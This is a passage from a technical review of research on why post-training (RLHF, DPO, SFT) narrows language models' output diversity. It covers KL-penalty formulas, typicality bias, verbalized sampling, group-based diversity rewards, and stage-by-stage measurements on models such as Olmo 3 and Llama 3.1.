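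Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with a nonzero probability before training still has one afterward. This is true, but the remaining probability can be so small that someone would have to sample 10²⁶ names to see the second one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that when β is low, collapse is the correct solution to the problem developers have set. On this view, a better algorithm would not help, because it would only get closer to that same narrow solution.

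Their argument rests on the odds between two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

When β is small, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. But when the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. If the starting model produces one of two equally good names 99 times as often as the other, the trained model will too, whatever β is. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where all correct solutions earn the same reward.

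Raters have no obvious reason to prefer an imaginary coffee drinker of 32 to one of 45. If they have no preference, the rewards are equal, and under the formula training preserves the starting model's spread of ages. Yet Mohammadi's experiment produced a narrow range. That range would then have to come from slight, perhaps accidental, differences in reward, or from the starting model, which for PPO has already been through SFT.

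GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers until their target probabilities match that of a good, likely one. With odds of 99 to 1 and β = 0.1, the rarer name would need a bonus of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

The formula describes the end of perfect training, but real runs stop earlier. It also implies that a larger β should preserve more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found the reverse in their summarisation experiment. Mohammadi argues that the penalty cannot prevent collapse, citing an OpenAI experiment in which raising β a hundredfold failed to restore performance on public language datasets. However, that experiment measured how well the model did its tasks, not how varied its answers were.

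### How a small majority takes over

Reward models usually represent disagreement among raters with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the difference in reward between two answers equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 60% of raters prefer it, the difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the optimal policy raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2, because its odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999/0.0001. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 51/49 preference becomes 98/2. A reward model could easily misjudge a preference by that much, so the winning answer might not be the one raters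 prefer.

This calculation avoids some of the uncertainty about reward scales, because people's choices fix the scale unless developers rescale the rewards afterwards. It still assumes that the two answers start out equally likely and that training reaches the optimum.

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty doing two jobs with one weight. It encourages entropy, meaning a wide spread of answers, and it encourages answers that the starting model considers likely. They gave entropy its own weight, $\lambda$, which changes the optimum to

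$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. With $\lambda = 1$, a 60/40 preference between two answers that were equally likely before training produces a 60/40 split in the model's output.

They tested the idea on Mistral-7B models, using a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the ordinary DPO model kept using the name "Dr. Amelia". Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced new names but also strings of nonsense. Setting $\lambda$ to twice $\beta$ gave varied names with much less nonsense. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, the new method always gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. Given 128 attempts at the hardest school-level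 mathematics problems, it also beat ordinary DPO by 10%, though ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium ones.

Quality still fell when $\lambda$ was too high, and the best settings lay between ordinary RLHF and full proportionality. One likely reason is noise in the ratings. Raters of the chat data disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably chance. Exaggerating the majority view filters out some of this noise, whereas a model that reproduced every split would also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

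### A taste for familiar text

The formula protects variety among equally good answers only if raters reward them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they do not, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

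The first term is the real usefulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The middle term is the bias. It uses the probability of the answer under a base model as a stand-in for how typical the text is. Among equally useful answers, the optimum after training becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, so common answers become even more common. The effect is like lowering the temperature, but on whole answers. If $\gamma$ were 3, a joke that started out twice as likely as another would end up eight times as likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more comparisons would not remove such a bias.

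As evidence, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

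This is good evidence that the bias exists, but not a reliable estimate of its size. The estimate uses log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average, then for a 100-token answer the equivalent $\alpha$ is about 0.006, and at β = 0.1 the exponent is only 1.06. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and a base model probably assigns lower probability to clumsy writing, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better prose.

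Their remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes instead of one, each with a probability, as if sampling from everything the model might say. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a range of answers. When asked directly to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye", the model wrote three times that Elara had vanished and that her side of the bed was cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

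Across poems, stories and jokes, output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with the method as with direct prompting, as measured with embeddings. After preference training, a 70-billion-parameter model kept 66.8% of its base model's diversity on poems with the method and 23.8% with direct prompting. Most of the loss with direct prompting had occurred during SFT, before preference training began, so typicality bias cannot explain all of it. The method also made simulated people more realistic. In role-played conversations about giving to charity, GPT-4.1 produced donations about as lifelike as those of a smaller model fine-tuned on real conversations. Quality fell somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

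It is less clear that the probabilities matter. Human judges rated the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all the benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared plain lists with lists that included probabilities, using simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain list covered 92.8% of the possibilities. Asking for probabilities in the same prompt reduced this to 87.2%, and the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt covered 77.6%. Asking for probabilities helped slightly with a small Llama model. Users who want variety can therefore start by asking for a list, which Mohammadi had rejected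 for simulated customers.

### Scoring answers one at a time

Mohammadi makes another argument that does not depend on the value estimate. The reward in RLHF is a function of one prompt and one answer, but people may also care about the whole set of answers a model gives. A rater who compares two customer profiles cannot see that the model had also named the last twenty customers Emily, so the rating does not penalize repeating the name.

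Some newer methods therefore score answers in groups. Li and colleagues, at Meta, multiply each answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Ordinary GRPO had cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, but this version raised it slightly, to 5.49, and the model also won more quality comparisons. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to narrow a model's output if the reward takes variety into account.

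*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles ("You are role 1", and so on), without being told what the roles are like. Each answer earns a bonus based on how far its meaning is from the closest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Further penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, since both are easy ways to make answers look different. Without a role instruction, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

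MoDA raised the embedding diversity of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.13 to 0.48 on open-ended prompts. The model's average score on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. The quality threshold was essential, because a version that rewarded diversity alone gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in roles.

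The gains were uneven. On a test of writing the title and abstract of a plausible future scientific paper, diversity barely rose and quality fell slightly. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, diversity on open-ended prompts reached 0.91, but accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 90.3% to 83.9%, and quality on a separate novelty test fell by almost a third.

A diversity score can miss a pattern that a reader would notice. In one printed example, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

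## Later tests of what is lost and at which stage, 2024 to 2026

### Which stage removes it

By 2025, studies had attributed the loss of diversity to different stages of post-training: SFT for reasoning problems, DPO for stories, and reward-based training for other creative tasks. The last finding came from *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, for which O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled setup. They measured how widely each model spread its next-token probabilities and how much its finished outputs differed. SFT and reward-based training affected the two measures differently, so which stage appears responsible depends partly on how diversity is measured.

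It may also depend on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a copy of the model after each stage. Its developers trained one base model with seven billion parameters in three ways:

- Think models reason in writing before they answer. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
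- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from more sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written reasoning and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

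| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Further SFT on more varied sources reduced the loss to 38%, so SFT can restore diversity as well as remove it. DPO then removed much more diversity from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had less left.

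The last row does not rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety, because the rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was right, and not from people's preferences, which can favour one style over another. The RL-Zero models also improved much less than the final Think model. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept the base model's variety partly because they stayed so similar to it.

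Most of the loss was in variety of meaning. On story prompts, the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A study of Olmo 3 that counted only repeated phrases would therefore have reported an improvement. In Mohammadi's experiments, both kinds of variety had fallen.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that answers were already very similar after SFT. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tulu 3, a set of post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. DPO and reinforcement learning made the answers only slightly more alike. They did not test the base models, so the results do not show how much of the similarity SFT introduced.

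A second experiment tested whether base models had the same habits. Given the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 mostly compared it to a thief.

Fine-tuning could easily strengthen such favourite answers but had trouble replacing them. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still answered "river" 48% of the time. It learned the sandwich comparison only after five to seven copies of the example.

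The experiment covered only five topics, all with many stock metaphors, but it suggests that SFT may not create all of the sameness that appears to come from it. A base model can imitate many kinds of writers, including a helpful assistant with predictable tastes. On this reading, SFT makes the model write like that assistant all the time.

The format of the prompt can have a similar effect. Chat software normally wraps a request in a template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on the same requests with and without the template. Across nine tasks, output was more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations were twice as far apart in meaning without the template. Marking the turns with just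 the plain words "user" and "assistant" also reduced variety.

Part of the gap between Mohammadi's two models may therefore come from the chat template. But removing the template to restore diversity can hurt performance, since Yun and colleagues found that models do worse on tasks such as school mathematics when the prompt's format differs from the one used in training.

SFT does not have to make a model too uniform. In September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared models with people by measuring how often two answers to the same question match. If four answers are equally likely, two random draws match 25% of the time. The model's match rate divided by the human rate is above 1 if the model is too uniform and below 1 if it is too varied.

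The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 real answers, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on too little data could move the ratio further from 1. The model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. On programming problems, two models' solutions were initially more varied than those of human programmers, and the other two models' were less varied. Training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

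The paper also proves a limit on the error. If $C(p)$ is the probability that two human answers match and $C(q)$ is the same probability for the model, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. If it is 0.01, the two matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that learns its examples well must therefore also learn how varied they are. Examples from two other models can teach it a narrow range, and answers from thousands of people a wide one. This could help with the overly uniform survey respondents that Suchecki and Florès found, but only for someone who already has thousands of real answers.

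### Whether the lost variety was worth having

A model's output can be varied because the model makes many different mistakes, as Mohammadi's base model did about Grace Hopper. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore built quality into their measure of diversity. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying only the form of the input, and sampled 32 programs per task. They then compared the programs in pairs, scoring a pair 0 if both programs failed or if both ran and gave identical outputs, and 1 otherwise.

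On this measure, the ranking reversed. Base models had looked the most diverse when compared by embeddings alone, but every kind of post-training raised this score, and preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models. The preference-trained models' working programs were more repetitive than those of the SFT models, but the preference-trained models scored higher because many more of their programs worked.

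The same reversal appeared on 100 story prompts, but the evidence there is weaker. GPT-4.1-mini rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, and a pair's score was the product of the two quality ratings and one minus the similarity. A model can therefore score higher through quality alone, even if its stories are less varied. Two stories with quality 0.4 and similarity 0.2 score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, while two with quality 0.8 and similarity 0.6 score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256, twice as much with half the variety.

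Karouzos and colleagues instead kept quality and diversity separate. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured the loss of diversity twice, first among all answers and then among correct ones only. If post-training had merely removed mistakes, the second loss would be close to zero. The share that remained varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
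| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among wrong answers. On IFEval, most of it was among answers that met the requirements and that a user might have wanted. Variety is useful in mathematics because one can sample many answers and take the most common. Doing this with 16 samples raised the base model's score on the school problems by 24 points. It raised the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's answers were nearly all the same. The Think model was still more accurate with one answer than the base model was with 16.

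The trade-off was sharpest for stories, which have no correct answer. The base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, again the judge, rated the final models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. It compared only two stories at a time, so the result shows that the individual stories were better but doesn't show whether the set was. The base model was also at a disadvantage because it had never learned to follow a request for a story.

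West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used tasks where predictable answers are a failure. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7 when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's choices were much more even, though it also chose 7 most often.

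The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always searched the likeliest hiding place. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and a perfectly random player would average 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51. The Tulu version scored 6 after SFT, −30 after DPO and −34 after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore lowered the score the most, by 45 points, while DPO lowered it by another 36 and reinforcement learning by only 4.

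Finally, West and Potts had people judge short poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models and ran separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

| | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
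| Full Tulu version | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem was about adenosine, receptors and synapses, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and the morning. The contests are better evidence of lost creativity than anything in Mohammadi's paper, because people judged originality directly. But there were just four contests, and each counted only its best poem. The same judges generally disliked the base model's work, whose typical poem ranked between tenth and eleventh of 15 for preference.

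Across all the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) but had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). Training on such judgements would reward pleasant poems and do little to keep a model's output original.

### Whether it is gone or only unused

Mohammadi argues that alignment leaves some of a model's possible token sequences "blocked". This isn't literally true, because no token's probability falls to zero. It matters more in practice whether a user can get the missing answers with a reasonable request. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers at once, often restores variety. But a model might also lose the ability to produce certain answers even when asked for them directly.

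Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested for this by training models to take one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. For example, one answer might favour the individual and the other the group. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six such cultural divides, then tested them on new questions. They used SFT on all three models. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO in separate runs, and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

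At first, the models could usually answer from either side when told to. During SFT, they soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every question. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt described it and told them to follow it. A weaker KL penalty worsened this loss, the opposite of what Kirk and colleagues had found for the variety of summaries.

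The models' failures to take the other side were mostly not refusals. When Dierking and colleagues described a view and asked which of the two answers expressed it, the models usually failed on the same questions. By the end of SFT, Llama-3.1 scored close to zero on both tests. The team then briefly trained it only to match answers to views. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the model largely kept its trained default.

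In this experiment, direct instruction did not restore the ability, but a little training did. So few updates are unlikely to have taught the model the opposing values from scratch. However, the two tests used similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with that kind of question. The multiple-choice format also made the loss look more complete than it was. Some models that no longer picked the other side's answer could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability later declined too.

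The training was deliberately one-sided, unlike a commercial assistant's, and it concerned values rather than creative writing. The result supports a weaker version of Mohammadi's claim, in which post-training can prevent ordinary prompts from eliciting some answers without erasing what the model needs to produce them.

### Newer models

The problem shows little sign of fading. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and, within each group, measured how much answers from different companies' models differed in meaning.

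On a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. When the model representing each company was chosen at random, the distance fell on both sets of prompts in all 1,000 selections.

This study cannot test Mohammadi's complaint that a single model repeats itself, because each model answered each prompt only once. It shows that switching to another company's model now brings less variety than it used to. Post-training is one possible reason, but the companies may also share training data or train on each other's outputs. The larger decline is also hard to interpret, because it was measured on ten objects and the researchers computed one embedding for each model's whole list of uses. Lists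 that became more alike in length or layout might therefore have seemed closer in meaning.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026), Matthews and Hamilton also looked at repetition within models. They collected more than 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in over 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models began about one poem in six with "in twilight's hush". Asked for a haiku about prison, one model opened with "Cold stone walls confine" and another, from a different company, with "Cold steel walls confine".

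Each model also used many rarer rhymes. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison is rough because the human collection had only 1,442 poems, and the top 1%'s share can change with sample size.

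Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning they can write varied poems but seldom do. The long tail of rare rhymes supports this only in part, because each model wrote just one poem for each of about 70,000 prompts. Many of the rare rhymes may come more from unusual subjects than from the model's range on any one subject. Sampling the same prompt thousands of times would distinguish between these explanations.
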